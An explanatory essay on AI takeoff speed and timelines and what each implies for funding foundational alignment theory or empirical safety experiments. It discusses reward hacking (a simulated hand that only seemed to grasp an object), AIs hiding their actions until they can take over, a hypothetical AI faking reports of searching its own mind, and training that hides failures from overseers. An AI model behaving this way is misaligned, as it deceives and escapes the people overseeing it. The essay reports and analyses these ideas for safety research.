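# Takeoff speed and AI timelines as separate reasons for funding safety theory or experiments

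## Timelines and takeoff speed are two different forecasts

AI safety research tries to make sure that advanced AI systems do what people intend and do not cause harm on a very large scale. Philanthropists have funded a good part of it since about 2015, and their reasons for choosing between very different kinds of research involve two forecasts. A *timeline* is the calendar time from now until a named level of AI exists. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A person can have a firm view of one and no view of the other, though people often mention them together, and each affects the value of a grant in a different way.

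A timeline forecast has to specify a level of AI. Since 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used *transformative AI* to mean AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Many forecasters prefer *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all of that work.

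Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety between 2015 and 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 under another name. In the 2010s it was the main center for *foundational theory*, which is mathematical and conceptual work, not tied to any existing system, on how any capable agent should reason and how people could align it with their intentions.

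MIRI's theory programme was known as *agent foundations*, and its core part as "highly reliable agent design". A typical example is the 2016 work on logical induction by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. They described an algorithm whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and MIRI did not intend it for that.

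*Empirical work*, by contrast, means safety experiments on AI systems that already exist. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 such answers. In another task, a simulated hand trained with the same method learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to grasp the object. This is an *informative failure*, meaning a failure in a weaker system that reveals a danger while people can still correct it.

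Timelines affect research mainly through *serial time*, the calendar time that research needs because its steps must happen in order, however many people work on it. Takeoff speed affects research mainly by changing how many informative failures people can learn from, since a very fast takeoff may leave them one chance to get alignment right. The value of an experiment on today's systems also depends on *paradigm continuity*, which is how much the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Funders who weigh these factors are estimating *leverage*, which is how much one extra unit of work changes the outcome in a given scenario.

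### One forecaster, two numbers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published both a timeline and a takeoff forecast in December 2025. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his timeline had a median date of mid-2032 for an "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. His 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was 2085. For takeoff, he gave a 60% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than three years, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one. Someone who expects the automated coder in 2050 could still accept his takeoff forecast.

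The two forecasts can also move in different directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, the project shortened its timelines slightly again but lowered its probability of a very fast takeoff. It lowered that probability because its revised model now includes the training a company must do before it can apply a software improvement.

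Some models cover only one of the forecasts. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a deliberately simple one, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It does not separate skill at software engineering from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Its author therefore presents it as a model of timelines and makes no claim about the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

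A takeoff is *fast* here if it lasts days to months, too short to test, fail and correct many times. It is *gradual* if it lasts years, with very useful but weaker AI in wide use beforehand. All four combinations with an early or a late date make sense:

- Soon and fast: the level of ability that sets off explosive growth is low, so AI reaches it before businesses have put weaker systems to much use.
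- Soon and gradual: AI automates science within a few years, but the loop in which AI improves AI needs factories, chips and machines as well as software. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, describes this view in Planned Obsolescence and sets it against the fast one with the same starting date, mid-2028.
- Late and gradual: each improvement in AI is hard to win, which delays the start and slows what follows.
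- Late and fast: computing power piles up for decades, and the method that finally works has a vast stock of it to run on. Kokotajlo considered this possibility in the December 2025 forecast, and it made him doubt that a late date must mean a slow takeoff.

### Three ways to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the vocabulary for takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

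*Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines a slow takeoff by economic growth instead of elapsed time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Statisticians could in principle check whether a takeoff met this test. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since world output has taken decades to double in recent times. A takeoff that passes the test could go directly from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

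A simple model in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts numbers on this. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose that AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
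| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first four years fall just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. This economy therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though most people would notice little in the first two years, and only three years after those two AI would produce three times as much as all humans combined. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. The AI Futures Project put the revenue growth of the leading AI companies at about 4.1 times a year at the end of 2025, from a base of roughly $20 billion. That rate is close to the threshold between slow and fast takeoff, but revenue is a poor proxy for output and fast-growing technology sectors have always levelled off,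 so it does not settle which kind of takeoff the world is in.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI can take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it can take over all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A task counts only if AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that firms would profit from automating it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

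Davidson divides the extra *effective compute* needed to train the stronger AI by how fast effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess is that training the stronger AI takes 10,000 times more, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight is plausible. He estimated that human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years. A fuller economic model with more bottlenecks raised that to about twelve, and letting AI automate part of the research lowered it to about five. A simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random gave a median of about three years.

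Davidson then adjusted the results by hand, because his model leaves out sudden jumps in capabilities and delays in putting AI to use. He kept three years as his median, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. In the median case in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away.

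Definitions of takeoff start and end at different events, so one person's forecast can be gradual under one definition and fast under another. Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is the whole of Bostrom's takeoff, to take less than a year. The three years in Davidson's own forecast fall almost entirely before Bostrom's takeoff begins. Those earlier years matter a great deal for safety research, provided the systems in use then fail in ways that help researchers understand later systems.

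### Would someone build a slightly worse version first?

Christiano argues that takeoff will be gradual because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI would have nearly as much effect on the world, so the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive. Investors also have a motive to fund weaker systems earlier, since anyone who could raise a given sum to train an AI that takes over the world could have raised half that sum six months before, trained a weaker one and profited from it. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

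Humans are the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but have had far less effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

In a written exchange on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky disputed that precursors will have proportionate effects, though not that they will exist. A nuclear pile just short of criticality existed an hour before the first critical one, and it produced almost no power. Changing the multiplication factor of a chain reaction from 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference to the result, and he expects AI that improves itself to behave in the same way. The world around an AI has thresholds too. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to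 act.

He took the chimpanzee comparison as evidence about design rather than about evolution's goals. A modest number of added genes turned an ape into an animal that could build spacecraft, so designs exist in which a small change yields a very wide gain in ability. He granted that current training methods might reach generality by a smoother path than evolution did, but not that a smooth path is the default.

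Yudkowsky also rejected economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed. He thought adoption, regulation and bureaucracy limit growth more than technology does. His example was that scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes the rest of the time. So he expected world output to stay on its trend until a powerful AI kills everyone. If he is right, Christiano's test will classify takeoff as "fast" even if weaker AI is impressive for years beforehand.

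Yudkowsky's examples refute the general claim that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. They do not show that AI has a threshold of this kind, and one of Christiano's predictions has since fared well. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, while Yudkowsky thought the interval might be a month or an hour. By August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI tools had roughly doubled the speed of software engineers at AI companies. His low-end figure was only 4%, but even that counts as the mediocre stage, which has already lasted longer than a month. Yudkowsky had already replied in 2021 that if systems like GPT-3, the language model of the day, count as precursors, then the interval had begun some time before and had done nobody any good. They still disagree about whether the general ability Yudkowsky has in mind will grow out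 of today's systems or develop separately.

### Why the forecasts are correlated

Christiano claimed that a slow takeoff means faster progress. The forum post *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* explains why, holding fixed how hard AGI is to build. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI speeds up research, earns money and attracts investment, all of which brings AGI closer. In a sudden takeoff, AI is of little use until the threshold, so research gets no such help and takes longer. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, noting that on a chart of both curves, the "slow" curve is higher at every point. With the same assumptions about the computing power that AGI needs, Davidson's model yields a median AGI date of 2043, against 2053 in Cotra's earlier forecast. Help from AI accounts for part of those ten years, along with higher spending on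 training and the possibility that enormous amounts of computing power for running AI could bring full automation sooner.

One commenter on the post objected that the argument needs more than a fixed difficulty, because the conclusion also depends on which milestone is assumed to arrive in the same year in both worlds. If that milestone is AGI, help from weaker AI then brings AGI forward in the gradual world, as the post claims. If it is an AI half as difficult to build, the sudden world reaches AGI first because it covers the remaining half faster. Another commenter pointed out that more money doesn't speed up research that already has all the money it can use. Yudkowsky similarly objected to Christiano's phrase because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects *later*, counting from today, than people who expect a fast one.

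The correlation he describes runs the other way, and it appears when the difficulty of AGI is uncertain. If AGI needs little more computing power than today's largest training runs, it comes soon. The gap in computing power between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them must also be small, since it cannot exceed the whole distance to AGI. Companies can cross that gap quickly because training runs still use only a small share of the world's chips, and companies can take a larger share. So if AGI is easy, the timeline is short and takeoff is fast. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, 17% had a feedback loop at least as strong as in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Among simulations in which coding became superhuman as early as 2027, the share was 35%. Cotra also thinks that slower takeoffs probably go with longer timelines.

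The second correlation usually matters more to a funder, because nobody knows how hard AGI is and new evidence about timelines is mostly evidence about that difficulty. Someone who changes her expected date from 2050 to 2035 because AI has turned out easier than she thought also has reason to expect a faster takeoff. If she then changes her grants and cites "short timelines", the change may be due to either her new timeline or her new expectation about takeoff speed.

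## Why a fast takeoff favours theory finished in advance

Someone who expects a fast takeoff has a reason to fund foundational theory whatever year she expects the takeoff to begin. Researchers at MIRI supplied most of the argument between 2014 and 2016. It has five steps:

1. A takeoff of days to months leaves time for very few rounds of building a system, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it.
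2. The worst failures appear only in very capable systems, so tests on weaker systems will miss them.
3. People therefore cannot gain confidence in the first very capable system by trial and error. They need to understand, before they run it, why it will behave well.
4. That understanding takes years to reach, because later results depend on earlier ones.
5. So researchers must start well before takeoff, and must work without the system that their theory is about.

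Takeoff speed affects how many rounds of testing people can run and how much theory they can still do once takeoff has begun. If a round takes three months, a three-year takeoff has room for twelve rounds and a two-month takeoff for none. The rest of the argument does not depend on speed. An AI could become able to deceive its overseers after ten years of gradual progress or ten days of explosive progress, and a hard theory takes mathematicians years in either case. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can accept both points and still think that researchers will have time to learn from weaker systems.

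### What MIRI claimed about speed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), illustrates the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design did without the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would have had no warning of this if they had tested their designs in a simulation containing only the features they thought relevant.

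Nate Soares used the same case in MIRI's 2015 account of its approach, and concluded that extensive testing of a superintelligent system is essential but not sufficient. The case shows that a search can exploit something the testers overlooked, and a more powerful search will presumably exploit more. It is weaker evidence for the claim that only theory can help, since Bird and Layzell found the radio by running a real circuit.

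Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to have the formal understanding to state precisely what problem a system should solve and to explain why that particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can work on the problem statement at any time, and MIRI did.

Soares and Fallenstein drew an analogy with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers then knew what their shortcuts were approximating. It still took them 46 years to build Deep Blue, which beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein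 thought researchers understood general intelligence about as well as Poe had understood chess.

MIRI looked for the missing ideas by asking what researchers would still be unable to do if the problem were far easier. Suppose they had a computer the size of Jupiter and only wanted to fill the universe with diamond. They knew how to write an impractical program that maximises a score it receives from outside, but such a program might seize control of the score. Nobody knew how to write a program that really pursued diamond, even for a computer of that size. It would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles.

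None of this depended on smarter-than-human AI arriving soon. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI put the arrival anywhere from 15 to 150 years away. MIRI also warned that progress would probably speed up as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change research direction near the end. That warning comes closest to an argument from takeoff speed, but MIRI made it only in passing. A year earlier, Soares had declined to make strong claims about how quickly AI would reach superintelligence.

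MIRI's researchers also doubted that ordinary AI research would produce the theory in time. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a flawed decision theory might be good enough to build a superintelligent system but not to make it safe. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations would be much worse.

### Logical uncertainty, worked through

One topic on the agenda was *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a box contains a complicated machine of levers and ramps, and a ball dropped in comes out of either an upper or a lower chute. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory covers.

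A person who has the full blueprint but has not yet traced the ball's path is also uncertain, but standard probability theory does not cover this kind of uncertainty. If the blueprint implies that the ball leaves by the upper chute, the axioms require anyone who is certain of the blueprint to give the upper chute a probability of 1. The theory therefore assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, which no real reasoner does. An AI that is considering a plan, or predicting what a piece of software will do, often knows all the rules but lacks the time to work out the result.

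One fix is to give some probability to possibilities that may turn out to be contradictory, and to discard each one when the reasoner finds the contradiction. Suppose the machine has two levers, and the ball leaves by the upper chute only if both tip left. Three statements can then each be true or false: lever A tips left, lever B tips left, and the ball leaves by the upper chute. The reasoner starts by giving the eight possible combinations equal probability. In this example, both levers do tip left.

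| What the reasoner has worked out so far | Combinations left | Probability of the upper chute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1/2 |
| The rule connecting the levers to the chute | 4 | 1/4 |
| Lever A tips left | 2 | 1/2 |
| Lever B tips left | 1 | 1 |

The blueprint determined the answer from the start, but at every stage the reasoner has a usable probability based on the work she has done so far.

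The hard part is choosing the starting weights. Equal weights work for three statements, but arithmetic has infinitely many. Gödel proved that no workable set of axioms settles all of them, so the reasoner has to spread her weights over the many complete ways of settling the rest. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined starting weights with attractive properties, and that year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate those weights. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, nobody was sure which properties the weights should have or which were possible. Garrabrant's 2016 work on logical induction answered part of this question using a different standard, the betting test described earlier.

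MIRI became interested in this because Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that would then create something smarter than itself. That system could not check its successor by working out everything the successor would do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It would have to judge from incomplete reasoning. If its method of judging made it overconfident, it might approve a seriously flawed successor, which might then make the same mistake. In a fast takeoff, people would not have time to examine each successor themselves.

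Formal logic makes the problem worse. A system could try to show that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons in a similar way. Results that go back to Gödel show that this kind of argument leads to contradictions in any sufficiently powerful formal system. MIRI's researchers had found partial ways round this in simplified models.

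MIRI wanted an ideal procedure for logical uncertainty to serve as a standard, as the complete game tree does for chess. Programmers could use it to say what a practical method was approximating and where it might break down. Soares's 2015 target gives some idea of how long such work takes. By 2020 he wanted a theory of an ideal agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about, and he called that very ambitious. In 2016 MIRI described logical induction as a promising step towards such a theory.

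### One chance at any speed

Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not seem to depend on a fast takeoff. He argues that people must align a dangerous AI on the "first critical try", since a failure would leave nobody to try again. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), ties the phrase to the first moment at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can recover from earlier failures.

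Yudkowsky (2022) says in *AGI Ruin* that human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the problem to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated S-shaped function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. A far simpler function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and validate it. He expects people to face the critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids. On this account, people lack time for trial and error, so the argument supports slowing AI down at least as strongly as it supports mathematical theory.

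In her Asterisk review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Clara Collier argued that people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that the AI in the book's scenario cannot improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their case did not need an intelligence explosion. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. What engineers know from earlier spacecraft helps, but they still have only one attempt because a miss kills everyone.

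Harms agreed that a long period with weaker AI would help people get better at alignment, by letting them learn from failures at related and probably easier goals. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to say the argument depended on an explosion of self-improvement. She still thought the book's scenario made sense only if the first AGI differed radically from the systems before it.

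A commenter on a later post by Yudkowsky, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), found a flaw in the asteroid comparison. If engineers can launch an interceptor, watch what happens and launch another, the asteroid sets a deadline, but they may get several attempts before it arrives. If they rely on a shield close to the Earth, they learn whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. AI resembles the shield to the extent that no earlier test is similar enough to the real event.

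The same discussion returned to Christiano's 2022 complaint that Yudkowsky conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had always asked whether people would learn *enough*, not whether they would learn anything. Others answered that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones, which the argument about one chance does not settle.

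Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Takeoff speed affects how similar those conditions can be. In a gradual takeoff, the last practice system can be only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, but in a fast takeoff the gap may be enormous because the system changes so much between rounds of testing.

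Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, even when the gap between them is small. Harms observes that an AI too weak to take over may avoid scheming because it would gain nothing, so the first AI that could succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. He thinks it is hard to say whether that will happen. A gradual takeoff therefore weakens the case for theory only if dangerous behaviour shows up in weaker systems before it becomes fatal.

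### Failures that training hides

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expects that if takeoff is gradual, many aspects of the alignment problem will appear first in commercial AI systems that do not threaten anyone's survival. One critic replied that people will train those systems to conceal the problems. Companies were already adopting reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an AI's behaviour and training favours whatever they approve of. On this view, companies gain by training until the problems are no longer visible, because customers do not complain about problems they cannot see. The risk of an AI takeover therefore never looks much more obvious than it does today.

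Shlegeris answered that wide public use would make faults obvious. He thought most machine-learning researchers would agree, largely from their own experience, that Facebook's news feed pursues clicks in a way that people are somewhat unhappy about. He also expected small AI disasters to make the risk more obvious, and noted that many people had become more worried about takeover over the previous five years just from seeing AI improve.

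His critic replied that the news feed shows the opposite. Users disliked a feed that chased clicks, so Facebook changed what it measured. After enough such changes, the remaining problems are those users do not notice or do not trace to the feed.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, made the fullest case that failures can stay hidden at any speed. Most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks humanity probably survives if alignment can work like that, so the dangerous cases are those in which the cycle breaks. A fast takeoff breaks it, and so does an AI that behaves well in order to deceive people, but Wentworth considers neither of these among the most robust ways for it to break. He describes several others:

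- A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, and they respond by letting the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that training on human approval does the same to AI, and calls it uniquely bad among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.
- A man asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage, gets one that works, and publishes the plans. It never occurs to him to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb.
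- A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode and another that the ritual lets people see far away, and he does not know enough to judge between them.
- Engineers find that lead in petrol makes engines run smoothly. To see the harm in a test, they would have had to run it for decades on a large scale.

More time would have helped with leaded petrol, because the evidence was accumulating. But the generator's owner could use his machine for years without learning that he should have asked about bombs, and the executive's problem gets worse with time, since every round of rewards hides more errors. In cases like these last two, a gradual takeoff gives people more rounds of testing but not better information.

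Wentworth anticipated the objection that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replied that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century technology. That explains why concealment has not been fatal so far, but not how often it would succeed against people looking for it. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object fits his account, because training on human judgements taught it to look successful, but researchers still caught it.

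Harms took up that question in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined a roughly human-level AI called Yunna, running as thousands of cooperating copies. Her developers train her to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct her or shut her down, but their idea of corrigibility is flawed, and she learns the flaws too. Specialists study her internal workings, she reasons in words they can read, and they set traps for her. Harms asked whether they could keep correcting her until she was fully corrigible. He thought they would probably fail, and Wentworth was sure they would.

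Harms gave rough odds of 25% that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the attempt, 50% that deception or hidden problems would, and 70% that confusion about what corrigibility really is would. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If the developers knew that no sudden jump would come, the figure would rise only to 15%. Harms was thinking aloud, and the individual numbers carry little weight, but they show how someone can expect a gradual takeoff and remain almost as pessimistic about trial and error. The largest of the three dangers is also conceptual, and theory might address it at any takeoff speed.

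In the comments, Wentworth challenged the premise that developers could reward Yunna for searching her own mind for schemes. He said they would be rewarding her report of a search, and she might find it easier to fake the search than to do it. Harms replied that a correct answer does not prove that an algebra student understands, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for essays, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth said that this works badly in practice. He argued that people who use something easy to observe as a sign of something hidden have usually misunderstood how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the sign.

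This goes too far as a general rule, because teachers can tell which students understand algebra. It is more convincing when applied to an AI that knows its examiners are watching, a difficulty Harms acknowledged. He suggested making copies of Yunna believe that nobody is watching, and granted that the developers could not do this perfectly. He replied that imperfect tests are still evidence, which seems right, and they are more useful when researchers can run many independent ones. A gradual takeoff gives researchers time to develop such tests, for instance ways of reading a model's internal states that do not depend on its own reports.

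Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy based on the hope that developers can catch and fix a misaligned model even if nobody has solved alignment, provided they make the safeguards for doing so a top priority. The strategy requires failures that people can detect and enough time to correct them, so a fast takeoff weakens it much more than it weakens a theory that is already finished.

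### What theory can vouch for

Wentworth also remarked that fields without good feedback mostly make no progress or fake it. He was criticising people who trust misleading tests, but the remark applies equally to foundational theory. A proof gives a mathematician excellent feedback on whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but none on whether a future AI will satisfy them. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2026 that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe.

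Soares defended the method by pointing to past successes. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation before anyone had a modern computer. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes, and Shannon did something similar for chess. These cases show that people can sometimes build useful theory long before its application. They are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because Soares chose successes and most foundations that led nowhere are forgotten. Engineers also learned which parts of these theories mattered by building things, and their early computers and chess programs could fail without killing anyone.

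When MIRI published its agenda, one reader objected that safety and capability would have to develop together. Engineers knew the basic laws behind bridges and aircraft, he said, but still had to experiment because they could not derive the behaviour of materials and airflow from those laws. Soares agreed that practical work was necessary both before and after theory, but he thought the AI systems of the time were too unlike general AI for experiments on them to have a high chance of being relevant. Someone who shared his views about takeoff but expected the first dangerous systems to resemble existing ones would therefore have had much less reason to prefer theory.

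The reader also doubted that an ideal of general intelligence exists. Intelligence might be a changing collection of learned rules of thumb that don't approximate any ideal, in which case a theory of the ideal reasoner would not describe anything people build. Soares answered that designing an intelligent system with unlimited computing power must be easier than designing one with limited power, so if nobody can do the easier task, something important is missing from their understanding. This is a good reason to think there is something to discover, but a weaker reason to think engineers will need it.

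A correct theory helps only if people act on it. According to one commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post, at least two people had calculated before the Chernobyl accident the conditions under which a reactor of that type could explode, and had described them in classified reports. The authorities judged the technical fix too expensive and relied on instructions to keep the reactor away from those conditions. The operators had no display showing how close they were, and had to get the figure from a computer in another building. In a fast takeoff, developers would also have to apply their theory under pressure and with little time.

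The requirement Soares and Fallenstein set in 2014 limits theory in the same way. Researchers can state the problem in advance, but they can't show that a particular system solves it until somebody has designed that system. If takeoff lasts two months, they have to show this within two months, and the less the system resembles anything in the theory, the longer it will take.

In 2016, MIRI hoped to influence the design of general AI by giving the field ideas early enough that the first developers would choose among methods they understood well. Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that MIRI's agenda would help much. The plan also depended on AI researchers adopting those ideas over years, so it would help less if general AI arrived soon and came from existing methods. MIRI started a separate machine-learning agenda in 2016 for that case.

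## Why early work may count most if takeoff is fast

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still have reason to fund work that would help only if one happened. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one such reason, which depends on how much safety work other people will do later.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that if takeoff lasts for years, the public will see the danger coming, and safety work could get as much support as work on climate change, or more. The total amount of safety work could reach perhaps hundreds of times what people had done before, and each hour could be worth several times more because researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with. Cotton-Barratt and Ord granted that some research has to happen in sequence, but they expected the quantity of later work to outweigh that. A slow takeoff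 also leaves more time for sequential work.

If takeoff lasts only weeks, almost none of this happens, and people have to rely on whatever a small number of researchers finished beforehand. An extra piece of research adds much more to that small total than to the large one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommended that safety researchers generally focus on fast takeoff as a hedge, although they thought slow takeoff more desirable.

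### An illustrative sum

The size of this effect depends on how the chance of success rises with the amount of work. Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Suppose that a problem needs a fixed but unknown amount of work between *x* and *y*, and that every doubling of the work within that range is equally likely to solve it. The chance that *z* units will be enough is then ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*), and one more unit adds a chance of about 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)). Since ln(*y*/*x*) does not depend on *z*, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to total work.

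The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Say the problem needs between 10 and 100,000 units, and that people will do 100 units if takeoff is fast and 10,000 if it is gradual. They then have a 25% chance of solving it in the fast case and a 75% chance in the gradual one. A funder who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% can compare two grants, each of which helps in only one case:

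- Work for a fast takeoff: 0.1 / 100 = 0.001
- Work for a gradual takeoff: 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00009

An extra unit of work for a fast takeoff is worth about eleven times as much as one for a gradual takeoff, even though this funder considers a gradual takeoff nine times as likely. The table shows how the ratio of their values changes with the funder's forecast and with how much more work a gradual takeoff brings. A ratio above 1 means work for a fast takeoff is worth more.

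| Chance of a fast takeoff | 3 times the work | 10 times | 100 times | 300 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 4.3 | 43 | 129 |

If a gradual takeoff brings a hundred times as much safety work as a fast one, a funder who sees only a 1% chance of a fast takeoff would be indifferent between a grant for work on fast takeoff and a grant for work on gradual takeoff. Funding work on fast takeoff is therefore weak evidence that the funder expects a fast takeoff.

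The calculation compares scenarios but doesn't show which research helps in each. To justify funding foundational theory, a funder would also have to believe that trial and error fails in a fast takeoff and that theory would work. Theory with only a one-in-eleven chance of applying to the systems people actually build is worth about as much as an experiment that is certain to help in a gradual takeoff.

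The rule also fails when people know something about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's example is a problem that includes a predictable part needing 1,000 units of work. If safety is like that, going from 100 units to 101 achieves nothing in a fast takeoff, and the extra unit has value only if takeoff is gradual. People who think alignment is extremely hard therefore have the least reason to think that a little more work would help in a fast takeoff, though they have the most reason to fear one.

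A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post raised a similar point. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep, extra work is worth most somewhere in the middle. The reply was that nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is, so the adjustment should be modest. An S-curve is also more plausible on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where an extra unit of work may well be worth more near the start than in the middle. That is a fair answer for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, but many people who make the leverage argument have firm views about it.

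### Can a late crowd replace an early start?

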